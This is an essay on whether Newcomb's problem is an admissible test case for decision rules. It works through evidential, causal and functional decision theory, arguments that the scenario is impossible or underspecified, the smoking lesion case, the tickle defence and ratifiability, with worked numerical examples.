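# Whether Newcomb-Style Problems Are Admissible Test Cases for Choosing Decision Rules

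## Newcomb's problem and what it is used to test

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. In it, someone picks between boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have since used it mainly to test decision rules, which are procedures that take a description of a choice and return one of the options. Some rules that usually return the same option return different ones in Newcomb's problem.

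People also disagree about whether Newcomb's problem should be used to test decision rules. Some critics argue that the scenario could never occur. Others accept that it could, but think it is unfair to one kind of chooser, or so unlike ordinary life that a bad result on it means little. These objections concern admissibility, which is whether a case should count for or against a rule. A person can accept or reject them without knowing which boxes to take.

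### The boxes and the prediction

A predictor with a long record of correctly forecasting people's choices sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). Before the choice, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The chooser knows all this, and the predictor knows that the chooser knows. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the chooser to leave the matter to a coin or some other random event. He repeats this condition in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column made up mostly of Nozick's comments.

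| | Forecast was one-boxing (million in the box) | Forecast was two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick said that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor's accuracy but gave no figure for it. Both of his boxes were opaque. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the $1,000 box transparent, which changes nothing of substance, and sets the accuracy at 90 per cent. In this version R, the probability that the prediction is right given the option chosen, is 0.9.

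People who one-box almost always find the million, and people who two-box almost always find the opaque box empty, so one-boxing seems better. The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. One option dominates another if it pays more in every possible state and the choice does not affect which state holds. The choice cannot affect a past prediction, so two-boxing dominates.

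The clause about what the choice affects matters because the same payoffs also fit a table whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". In that table, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither option is better in both columns. The columns have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 whichever option the chooser takes. But the choice helps to settle which column is the actual one, since the forecast is already in place and switching options turns a right prediction into a wrong one. In the table above, the choice has no influence on the column, but the probability of each column changes with the option chosen. Most of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence a chooser should care about, and the two oldest rules in the debate differ on this.

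### What the rules recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) selects the option with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) selects the option whose causal effects have the highest expected payoff. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, writes both as weighted sums. Let the S's be the possible states, none of which the choice affects, and let V(S & A) be the value of doing A in state S:

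- EDT maximises Σ Pr(S | A) · V(S & A)
- CDT maximises Σ Pr(S) · V(S & A)

EDT and CDT differ only in how they weight each state. EDT uses the state's probability given the act, and CDT uses its unconditional probability.

Suppose that each dollar is worth as much as the last. With R = 0.9, EDT gives

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

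and so recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. For a general R, EDT one-boxes when

1,000,000R > 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so the condition becomes 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, which means the predictor need be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. His version also covers a predictor who is more accurate about one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse, in which case the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold.

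For CDT, let p be the chooser's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p. Two-boxing has 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is 1,000,000p + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the values of p and R. Accuracy can still affect p. A CDT user who is certain of two-boxing and knows that R = 0.9 should put p at 0.1 and expect $101,000. But under CDT, the user compares that sum with the $100,000 expected from one-boxing at the same p, not with the $900,000 that a typical one-boxer expects. So two-boxers need not believe they can outwit the predictor. Nozick noticed that many of Gardner's readers attributed this mistake to them, although the defender of dominance fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is right.

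The main reason to accept a rule with that result is a family of cases in which acting on a correlation looks foolish. In Nozick's example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would slightly prefer to be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore choose baseball to make the disease less likely, because nothing he does now can change who his father is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines CDT by its requirement that the link between option and outcome be causal rather than merely evidential. CDT recommends the academic career, while EDT, on a simple reading of the story, recommends baseball.

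Functional decision theory (FDT), a later rival to both EDT and CDT, selects the output that would be best if every copy or prediction of one's decision procedure gave that same output. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the research website Alignment Forum, states the principle behind the wider family to which FDT belongs. It says to decide as though choosing the logical output of one's own decision algorithm, since that output bears on both the prediction and the act. If the predictor works by modelling the chooser's procedure and is right nine times in ten, FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT and recommends one-boxing. In the hereditary disease case, FDT should by its definition ignore the correlation and agree with CDT instead, because a gene is neither a copy nor a prediction of anyone's reasoning.

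### Two ways to count the case against a rule

A critic can use Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to a decision rule, arguing that the rule is wrong because it recommends a plainly wrong option. For example, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1984 Stanford dissertation, takes dominance to give the rational answer and concludes that the problem refutes Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT.

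A critic can also use Newcomb's problem as a payoff test, which faults a rule because its users end up poorer. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* puts this argument, which philosophers call "Why Ain'cha Rich?", bluntly: one-boxers tend to walk away rich, two-boxers tend to walk away poor, and rich is better. The test requires no prior opinion about which option is rational, but it does require a measure of how well a rule does. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the literature seldom supplies one. He cites James Joyce, who declares CDT right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares, who declare EDT right, all without stating a standard of performance. He adds that the quantities EDT and CDT maximise cannot serve as the standard, because they rank acts without referring to the rules that produce them.

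A counterexample to a decision rule depends on a judgement about which choice is right, and people disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Of the first 148 letters from magazine readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that the predictor could not exist, and five proposed some form of cheating. These readers chose to write in, so the ratio is weak evidence about people in general, but a refutation should rest on more agreement than this.

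Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, found that individuals also waver when the amount in the smaller box changes. If it is $1, few people still two-box, though the dominance argument is exactly as good as before. If it is $900,000, few are comfortable leaving it behind, though EDT with R = 0.99 recommends one-boxing for any amount below $980,000. He concluded that no one fully trusts the argument they follow in the original case, and proposed giving each rule a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. With the standard stakes and R = 0.9, EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If the weights add up to one, any weight on EDT above 1/800 therefore produces one-boxing, even for someone almost wholly convinced by CDT.

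Comparing Newcomb's problem with an easier case doesn't fully settle how to decide it. In comments that Gardner printed, Nozick warned that whatever makes one case hard and a similar case easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who uses the hereditary disease case as a guide to the boxes therefore needs to explain why the boxes are less clear without giving a reason to decide the two cases differently.

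The standard objections therefore do different damage depending on the use. Take the claim that the scenario is impossible. If no predictor could exist, no one ever loses money by two-boxing, and the payoff test has nothing to report. The counterexample may survive, depending on what a decision rule is for. Nozick compares principles to devices such as a temperature regulator, which can do its job well even though it would fail in extremes that hardly ever arise. If a principle has to cover only the cases that will, would or could arise, he argues, people who think a case impossible may reasonably decline to treat it as a counterexample. Someone who wants a rule to state what rationality is, everywhere, has no such excuse. (A description that contradicts itself is another matter, since it has no right answer for a rule to miss.)

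Rarity likewise weakens the payoff test but not the counterexample. A loss that almost nobody suffers barely changes a rule's average payoff, but one clear counterexample refutes a universal claim however seldom the case comes up. The complaint about strangeness has the opposite effect. Lewis reports that some philosophers refuse to rely on intuitions about "goofball cases" unlike real decisions. This threatens the counterexample but not the payoff test, whose sums require no intuition about what is rational. The charge that the predictor simply rewards irrationality is aimed at the payoff test, and it does not affect someone who already judges two-boxing irrational on grounds other than winnings.

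### The order of the checks

Gallow points out that contributors to a single volume mean different things by "Newcomb's problem". José Luis Bermúdez applies the name only where EDT and CDT disagree, Joyce sets five conditions of his own, and Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the chooser should regard the choice as causing the prediction, in which case the two rules agree. Anyone judging the case therefore has to start from a description rather than the name, and should first ask whether the described scenario is possible and whether the description is complete enough to apply the rules. CDT, in particular, gives no recommendation until the causal relations are specified.

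Once a case is fully described, the judge has to check whether the rules recommend different choices in it. This is less obvious than the calculations above suggest. Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases a chooser can gather all the readily available information about the prediction beforehand, so the act itself reveals nothing further and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. If that is right, such a case cannot favour either rule over the other, and the judge has to see whether anyone can construct a realistic case in which the two rules disagree.

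The question of fairness arises when users of different decision rules receive different payoffs. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what an agent chooses or would choose, and not on the rule it uses to choose. A problem in which the predictor fined people for believing in causal decision theory, regardless of which boxes they took, would clearly be unfair. Whether Newcomb's problem is fair is harder to decide.

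Even if a case is fair, the judge has to choose how to score the rules. The figures of $900,000 and $101,000 compare people whose boxes mostly have different contents, while the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing compares two options for someone facing the same boxes. Once the judge has decided which comparison measures a rule, they can ask how heavily the result should weigh against a rule that does well elsewhere. That depends partly on how often anyone will meet such a predictor.

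## Checking that the scenario is possible and fully specified

People who call Newcomb's problem impossible may mean that its description contradicts itself (logical impossibility), that the laws of nature rule it out (physical impossibility), or that nobody will ever have the means and motive to set it up (practical impossibility). Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, makes the practical objection. He calls the problem, even with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, goes much further and holds that "no conceivable kind of situation" fits everything the story seems to specify. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes and rejects both claims.

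EDT and CDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.5005, so an argument against perfect prediction rules out only the version of the case where R is 1. Neal doesn't consider a perfect predictor because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world or how a chooser could be certain of facing one. Nozick presumed that everyone would two-box if R were only 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still one-box.

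### Arguments that need a perfect predictor

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares the problem with the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He derives a similar contradiction from two premises:

1. The chooser picks the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.
2. The predictor forecasts whatever the chooser picks.

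Slezak concludes that Newcomb's problem has no right answer, because its conditions together describe someone who picks the opposite of what that same person picks. He thinks the problem still puzzles people because they try to include a prediction of their own behaviour in their deliberation, which creates an illusion, as an impossible drawing does.

The premises do contradict each other, but the first isn't part of Newcomb's problem. The chooser never sees the forecast and wants money, not to prove the predictor wrong. A person can one-box after a forecast of one-boxing without any contradiction. The first premise fits a variant in which both boxes are transparent. As Neal points out, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million, and only one on seeing none, makes every possible forecast wrong, so a perfect predictor of that person is logically impossible. The contradiction also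 requires the second premise to hold without exception, and Slezak's own predictor is right only 95 times in 100.

Slezak also argues against Simon Burgess, who in 2004 gave the story an ordinary causal structure. In Burgess's version, the predictor scans the chooser's brain, and the brain state at that moment causes both the forecast and the later choice. Slezak replies that the relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which comes too late to cause the forecast unless causation runs backwards. If the predictor relies on an earlier state, the chooser might decide otherwise in the time between. But the earlier state only has to correlate with the decision most of the time. The possibility of a late change explains why a 95 per cent accurate predictor sometimes errs, and is a problem only for a predictor who is never wrong.

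Slezak proposes a laboratory version in which scalp electrodes detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer uses that activity to fill the box or leave it empty. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his claim that no causal account can fit the story. Neal objects that less than half a second is too short to think after the computer has settled the contents, and that any thinking before then could influence the forecast.

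An analysis based on self-reference doesn't have to reach Slezak's verdict. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) also starts from a similarity between truth and rational choice, but he proposes a principle that blocks self-referring reasoning and then discusses Newcomb's problem under that principle.

A simpler argument for a contradiction, based on coin tosses, rules out only a predictor who would succeed with any population. If every chooser decided by tossing a fair coin, a predictor who couldn't foresee the tosses would be right no more than half the time, not nearly always, as the scenario requires. But a predictor can still have a good record among people who mostly don't toss coins. If a tenth of choosers do, and the predictor is right for 95 per cent of the others, overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent.

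Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, cite a similarly limited mathematical result, which is that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. They grant that this does not resolve the paradox. A predictor that fails on some other task can still be good at predicting which boxes people will take.

### Arguments meant to hold at any accuracy

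Mackie asks how the predictor manages it. In his telling a "seer" has been right about every player so far, and the prize is only $10,000, because he finds it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. His argument, much condensed, is this:

1. A long run of correct forecasts must have some explanation.
2. Every conceivable explanation gives up part of the intended story, such as contents that the choice cannot affect or a choice that is really open.
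3. So no situation fits the whole story.

Trickery is one possible explanation for the predictor's success. On the Kris Yotam wiki, the article *Newcomb's Problem* describes a predictor who always puts the million in the opaque box and removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player goes for the transparent one. One-boxing is then reasonable because the choice causally affects whether the million stays in the box. Backward causation would also let the choice affect the contents, but Nozick excluded it. Alternatively, the predictor may read the player's character. If character settles the choice, Mackie considers it "idle" to ask what the player should do.

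The argument works only if its second premise covers every case, and Bermúdez, himself a critic of Newcomb's problem, doubts that Mackie has covered them all. I think the premise fails when the predictor relies on the chooser's character. Mackie qualifies his view for cases where character does not rigidly determine the choice, and these include every case where a fallible predictor relies on character. A waiter may guess a regular customer's order correctly nine times in ten, but the customer still reads the menu and chooses. Such a guess leaves the choice open in the ordinary sense, and nothing the customer does later can alter it.

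Near-perfect accuracy is harder to accept. Slezak quotes McKay's suggestion that someone who saw such an extraordinary record might suspect cheating, or doubt that the choice has no influence on what is in the box. That reaction is sensible, and it means that evidence for near-perfect accuracy is also evidence against the causal facts the chooser is meant to believe. At 60 or 90 per cent accuracy, this conflict is much smaller.

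Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, object to the description itself. They claim that their argument works whatever the predictor's reliability or method, and whatever the sums in the boxes:

1. To face Newcomb's choice, a person must believe that the contents depend on a forecast of how many boxes they will take. Without that belief, two-boxing is trivially right.
2. The phrase "how many boxes they will take" is incomplete until someone adds the circumstances.
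3. Those circumstances include the belief in step 1, so spelling them out brings back the same incomplete phrase, and this never ends.
4. The only way to stop is to let the phrase mean "two boxes". But anyone who believes that the forecast was two boxes should obviously take both, and the problem becomes trivial.
5. Nobody can understand an infinitely long description, so nobody understands Newcomb's problem.

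The weak point is the requirement in steps 2 and 3 for a full description. A forecast can identify an event by its time and place. "How many boxes Ann takes at noon on Tuesday" identifies one event, even though Ann will know about the forecast and the phrase mentions none of her beliefs. Pollsters forecast elections in which the voters have read the polls, and people can understand those forecasts without getting caught in a regress. On this reading, the forecast is about whatever number of boxes Ann actually takes, and step 4 leaves out this possibility.

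Maitzen and Wilson consider a version that replaces the prediction with conditional probabilities, on which the million is likely to be there if the person one-boxes and unlikely if they two-box. They object that a conditional probability is a ratio with the probability of the condition as its denominator, so these figures are undefined unless the chooser gives one-boxing a probability above zero. A rational chooser, they argue, would do that only if they already accepted the figures. This assumes that the chooser knows what rationality requires, and is certain that they will comply, before deliberating. Someone who is still deciding gives one-boxing a probability above zero, so the conditional probability is defined.

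By similar reasoning, they also declare the one-shot prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Students seem to grasp this in a few minutes, so the regress argument more likely contains a mistake. Slezak also thinks Newcomb's problem has no right answer, but he finds the circularity "perfectly intelligible". In his view, the liar sentence causes trouble only because people do understand it.

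Slezak reports that Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, once thought Newcomb's problem must defeat Bayesianism, but by 2004 no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared it to Escher's staircase, where a climber who keeps going up arrives back at the start. His reason was that people with so much evidence about how their acts correlate with the state of the world can no longer see themselves as choosing freely.

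But evidence that a choice and a forecast probably match is not evidence about which choice it will be. The comparison with Escher also fails, because no solid object matches his drawing, but we can easily describe a population that matches Newcomb's story. For example, suppose 500 people lean towards one-boxing and 500 towards two-boxing, the predictor detects each person's leaning, and 50 people in each group choose against theirs.

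| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxed | 450 people | 50 people |
| Two-boxed | 50 people | 450 people |

The predictor predicts correctly for 90 per cent of the people in each row, and no choice affects what is in the boxes. Since the description has a model, it is consistent. Changing the 50s to 200s and the 450s to 300s gives a predictor with R = 0.6. The model shows only that the scenario is logically possible, not that anyone could detect the leanings or that EDT would still recommend one-boxing to people who knew their own leanings.

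More recently, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) accepts that the scenario may be coherent but argues that no one could rationally believe they were in it. He starts from Terence Horgan's idea of "act-independent knowledge", meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act one will perform. He argues that to know that one's act will match the forecast, one must either know both the act and the forecast or know of some law connecting their causes. The first would require knowing the act in advance. A connecting law either takes the choice away or leaves one free to break the connection through deliberation.

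A person can know that two things match without knowing what either one is. Someone holding two unopened copies of the same newspaper knows that the headlines agree. The people in the predictor's record also deliberated, and most of them still chose as forecast. A chooser with no sign of being different from them has a reason to expect that their own choice will match the forecast too, even though it is still up to them.

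Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Graham Priest, who treats it as a dilemma with no rational solution. Burgess likens it to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and keeps the money whether or not they drink it. In both problems, he argues, someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. This could explain why people feel pulled in two directions even if the story contains no contradiction, since one reason concerns an intention and the other an act.

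He had already suggested in his 2004 paper that a chooser can influence the common cause by committing to one-boxing. Slezak calls this a futile attempt to outwit the predictor. Slezak may be right, but a scenario can be possible even if no one can exploit it.

### What the description has to settle

A possible scenario may still be too vague for a decision rule to return an answer. For example, Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 that "the predictor is nearly always right" might mean only that most forecasts are right overall. EDT needs the predictor's accuracy given each choice.

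Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 people two-box, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99 per cent of the time, because it is right about every two-boxer and wrong only about the ten one-boxers. One-boxers always find the opaque box empty, so under EDT one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000, and EDT recommends two-boxing. The average of the predictor's accuracies for two-boxers (1) and one-boxers (0) is 0.5, just below Lewis's threshold of 0.5005. A predictor that is right about 99 per cent of each group has the same overall accuracy, but with that predictor EDT recommends one-boxing.

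Levi concluded that the problem as stated has no determinate solution. Neal supplies the missing condition by requiring accuracy R for each choice, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. This works, but a judge has to check that a case includes the condition. For example, Mackie's seer has been right about everyone who has played, but if all of those players two-boxed, that record gives no evidence about what happens to one-boxers.

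Wolpert and Benford think that the story leaves something more basic open, namely which probability model is in use. They describe two reasoners. "Fearful" believes that the predictor fixes the chance of each forecast given each choice, while the chooser sets the chances of the choices:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

In that model one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. "Realist" believes that the chooser can set those chances independently of the forecast:

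P(choice, forecast) = P(choice) × P(forecast)

In Realist's model, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff whatever the forecast probabilities are. Wolpert and Benford show that the two models are incompatible. If someone two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, then in Realist's model a forecast of two-boxing must be equally likely whether this person ends up taking one box or both. But a predictor of accuracy R forecasts two-boxing with probability R for those who two-box and 1 − R for those who one-box, and these are equal only if R = 0.5. At any other accuracy, whether 60 per cent or 100, the models conflict unless the chooser is certain to take one particular option. Wolpert and Benford infer that the paradox comes from treating two different games as one, and that the best choice is clear once the game is specified.

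Neal replies that Realist's model leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the story. If forecast and choice are independent, the predictor's accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers average exactly one half, the same as for a coin toss. CDT does not need that model either, because the unconditional probabilities it uses are compatible with a strong correlation between choice and forecast.

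In the population of 1,000, the rows of the table give a 90 per cent chance of the million for one-boxing and a 10 per cent chance for two-boxing. EDT uses these figures and recommends one-boxing. CDT uses the column totals, which put the chance at 50 per cent either way, and recommends two-boxing because its expected payoff is then $1,000 higher. Both calculations use the same table, so the two rules can give different recommendations within one model. Wolpert and Benford miss this possibility because their models contain only the choice and the forecast, whereas the people in the table also have leanings that influence both.

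Neal lists other conditions that most authors leave unstated. The predictor must fill the boxes before the chooser deliberates, and the chooser must then have ample time to think. Each person must play only once and care only about the money from that game, since repeated play would give them a reason to build a reputation as a one-boxer. The population must also include both one-boxers and two-boxers, because if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and prediction would be trivial.

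His most demanding condition is that R must still be correct for the individual chooser, given everything that person knows. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, a chooser might suspect that they belong to an unusual tenth of the population to whom its record doesn't apply, but this is harder to believe if the predictor is 99.99 per cent accurate.

The remaining gap is how to treat people who choose at random. Under Nozick's stipulation, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects someone to toss a fair coin, so that person gets $500 on average, half of what two-boxing pays from the same boxes. This removes the incentive to randomise, but Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. He also mentions Scott Aaronson's proposal that a predictor who expects someone to one-box with probability p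 should put the million in the box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the rules still disagree, although the predictor's accuracy can fall as low as one half.

Some randomising is only apparent. A person might resolve to one-box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They don't know which choice they will make until they do the sum, but a predictor with a phone book could work it out beforehand.

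Neal uses a numerical example to show how real randomising affects a description that looks complete. Half of the choosers one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the outcome of any individual's randomising, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Among 1,000 people, 400 of the first group and 100 of the second can be expected to one-box, and the forecast is right for 400 of those 500. It is also right for 400 of the 500 expected two-boxers. An observer who collected the results would find R = 0.8 for each choice, well above the threshold for EDT.

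A member of the first group who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8, and who knows how the predictor works, can infer that the forecast was one-boxing and that the million is in the box. The forecast is then certain to be right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. Before they choose, the forecast has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and Neal suggests that a weaker condition could require only this. That condition would preserve the predictor's record, but EDT and CDT would still agree. A description that allows randomising must therefore state whether R is the accuracy an observer would measure or the accuracy the chooser should expect for each option, given all they know about their own decision.

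## Checking that the rules still disagree for an informed chooser

A case can be possible and fully described and still fail to separate EDT from CDT. One example is the population of 1,000 that shows Newcomb's story to be consistent, in which the predictor forecasts from people's leanings. Someone who knows how the predictor works and that they lean towards one-boxing can infer that the million is in the box. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more, so EDT recommends it, as CDT does.

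Decision theorists say that the leaning screens off the act as evidence. Given a known fact K, the act provides no further evidence about the state: Pr(S | A & K) = Pr(S | K) for every option A and state S. EDT then gives each state the same weight as CDT does, so the two rules must agree.

With the standard payoffs, the screening must be almost complete before the rules agree. Let a be the chance of the million given one-boxing, and b the chance given two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000a and two-boxing at 1,000,000b + 1,000, so it recommends one-boxing whenever the gap a − b is more than 0.001. When R = 0.9, the gap is 0.8. If self-knowledge reduced it to 0.01, the rules would still disagree.

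### The smoking lesion case

Suppose that an inherited lesion causes both lung disease and an urge to smoke. Smokers then fall ill more often, even though smoking does not cause the disease. Philosophers call this the smoking lesion case, and it goes back to a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher. It resembles Nozick's story of the hereditary disease, except that the lesion influences the choice through an urge that a person can notice.

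The numbers below are invented. Everyone with the lesion gets the disease and nobody else does.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge to smoke | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| No urge | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

Suppose smoking adds 10 points for each person and the disease subtracts 100. For someone who knows only the bottom row, the chance of having the lesion is 50 per cent given smoking and 20 per cent given abstaining. EDT values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the overall rate of 35 per cent for both options, so it values smoking at 10 − 35 = −25 and abstaining at −35, and recommends smoking.

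Now suppose the person notices the urge. The chance of the lesion is 60 per cent whether they smoke or not, so EDT values smoking at −50 and abstaining at −60. For someone who notices no urge, the values are 0 and −10. EDT therefore recommends smoking to both people and no longer disagrees with CDT. Noticing the urge is bad news, because it raises the chance of the lesion from 35 per cent to 60, but the person gets that news before choosing, and smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion.

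### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT call a noticeable sign like the urge a "tickle". Most choices come with nothing so convenient, and the tickle defence therefore needs a sign that every rational chooser has. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, published in 1982, found one in the chooser's own beliefs and desires. His argument has four steps:

1. If a common cause leads a rational person to perform an act, it does so only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
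2. The person believes that the common cause works in this way.
3. The person knows what their beliefs and desires are.
4. Given that knowledge, performing the act tells them nothing more about whether the common cause is present.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the choice from some feature of the chooser. If that feature affects the choice only through beliefs and desires that the chooser also knows, the act provides no further evidence about what is in the boxes, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Eells claimed that EDT recommends the same acts as CDT and the dominance principle in all the alleged counterexamples.

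This version relied on the assumption that the joint effects of a common cause are independent of each other given that cause. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober, 1986) dropped that assumption and based the defence on the nature of rational deliberation instead. But neither version explains much about how deliberation produces the required self-knowledge. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger asks whether the beliefs in question are those a chooser starts with or ends with. Jeffrey's answer was that people act on their final beliefs and desires, in which case the defence depends on where deliberation ends.

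### Where deliberation ends

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual change in q, the chooser's probability of two-boxing. At each moment, q moves towards the option with the higher expected payoff under EDT. Skyrms represented Eells's idea by making the gap between a and b shrink to zero as the chooser becomes certain of choosing either option.

For illustration, let the gap be 3.2q(1 − q), which equals 0.8 when q is one half. One-boxing then looks better, so q falls and the gap narrows. When q reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two options are worth the same. If q fell any further, two-boxing would look better and q would rise again. The chooser therefore stays almost sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only a chooser who began with q above about 0.9997 would end up certain of two-boxing.

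Since neither option is worth more in the stuck state, EDT arguably permits both, while CDT still forbids one-boxing. Eells replied with a model in which the chooser also feels some urgency to decide and so moves away from indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is neither a belief nor a preference about outcomes, and that a theory that includes it is no longer EDT.

His own repair removes the link between the gap and the chooser's certainty. The gap shrinks as the chooser learns about their own inclinations, and it keeps shrinking even when the two options have equal expected payoffs. He argues that this equality is a poor reason to stop thinking, because the act and the contents of the box are still correlated and there may be more to learn. A chooser in his model may move towards one-boxing for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and q rises to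 1.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that self-knowledge keeps closing the gap, and Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. He claims agreement between EDT and CDT only for choosers who act with "integrity", meaning that their choice depends only on their beliefs, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. A chooser may instead believe that the predictor knows more about how they decide than they do. Huttegger doesn't consider this belief irrational, though he finds it odd for someone to expect hidden factors to influence their own choice. The belief is also natural when the predictor has a long record of success, so his exception may cover the standard Newcomb story.

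Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice is, for that person at that moment, irrelevant to any past event, although other people can treat it as a sign of the past. If he was right, no chooser could treat one-boxing as evidence about a forecast already made. But his view rules out from the start the correlation that EDT is supposed to take into account, and Huttegger does not go that far.

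### Ratifiability and slips

Jeffrey also proposed a test that does not follow deliberation step by step. It separates the final decision from the act that carries it out. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the chooser has finally decided on it, no other option has a higher expected payoff. Suppose that the predictor forecasts decisions with R = 0.9, and that people occasionally fail to carry theirs out in ways nobody can foresee. The decision then screens off the act:

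| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to one-box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Having decided to two-box | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Someone who has decided to one-box would do better by taking both boxes, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, so EDT users who restrict themselves to ratifiable options two-box. This result depends on treating acts as the options and the decision as already made. An EDT user choosing between decisions rather than acts would decide to one-box, because that decision is still excellent evidence that the million is there.

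The test can also disagree with both rules. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an example by Eells and William Harper in which an almost perfect predictor has forecast only whether the chooser will take option C:

| | Forecast was C | Forecast was not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. Someone who decides on A should expect a forecast of "not C", which makes B better, and someone who decides on C should expect a forecast of C, which makes A better. Without the ratifiability test, EDT recommends C, worth about 4, over B, worth about 3. CDT's recommendation depends on the chooser's initial probability that the forecast was C: B if it is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper took B to be the right answer. Armendt, who defends CDT, sees no mistake in choosing A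 or C when CDT recommends it. He thinks the chooser would remain happy with a ratifiable choice, which is pleasant but doesn't make the choice correct. Adding ratifiability to EDT therefore produces a third rule, which a judge should test separately.

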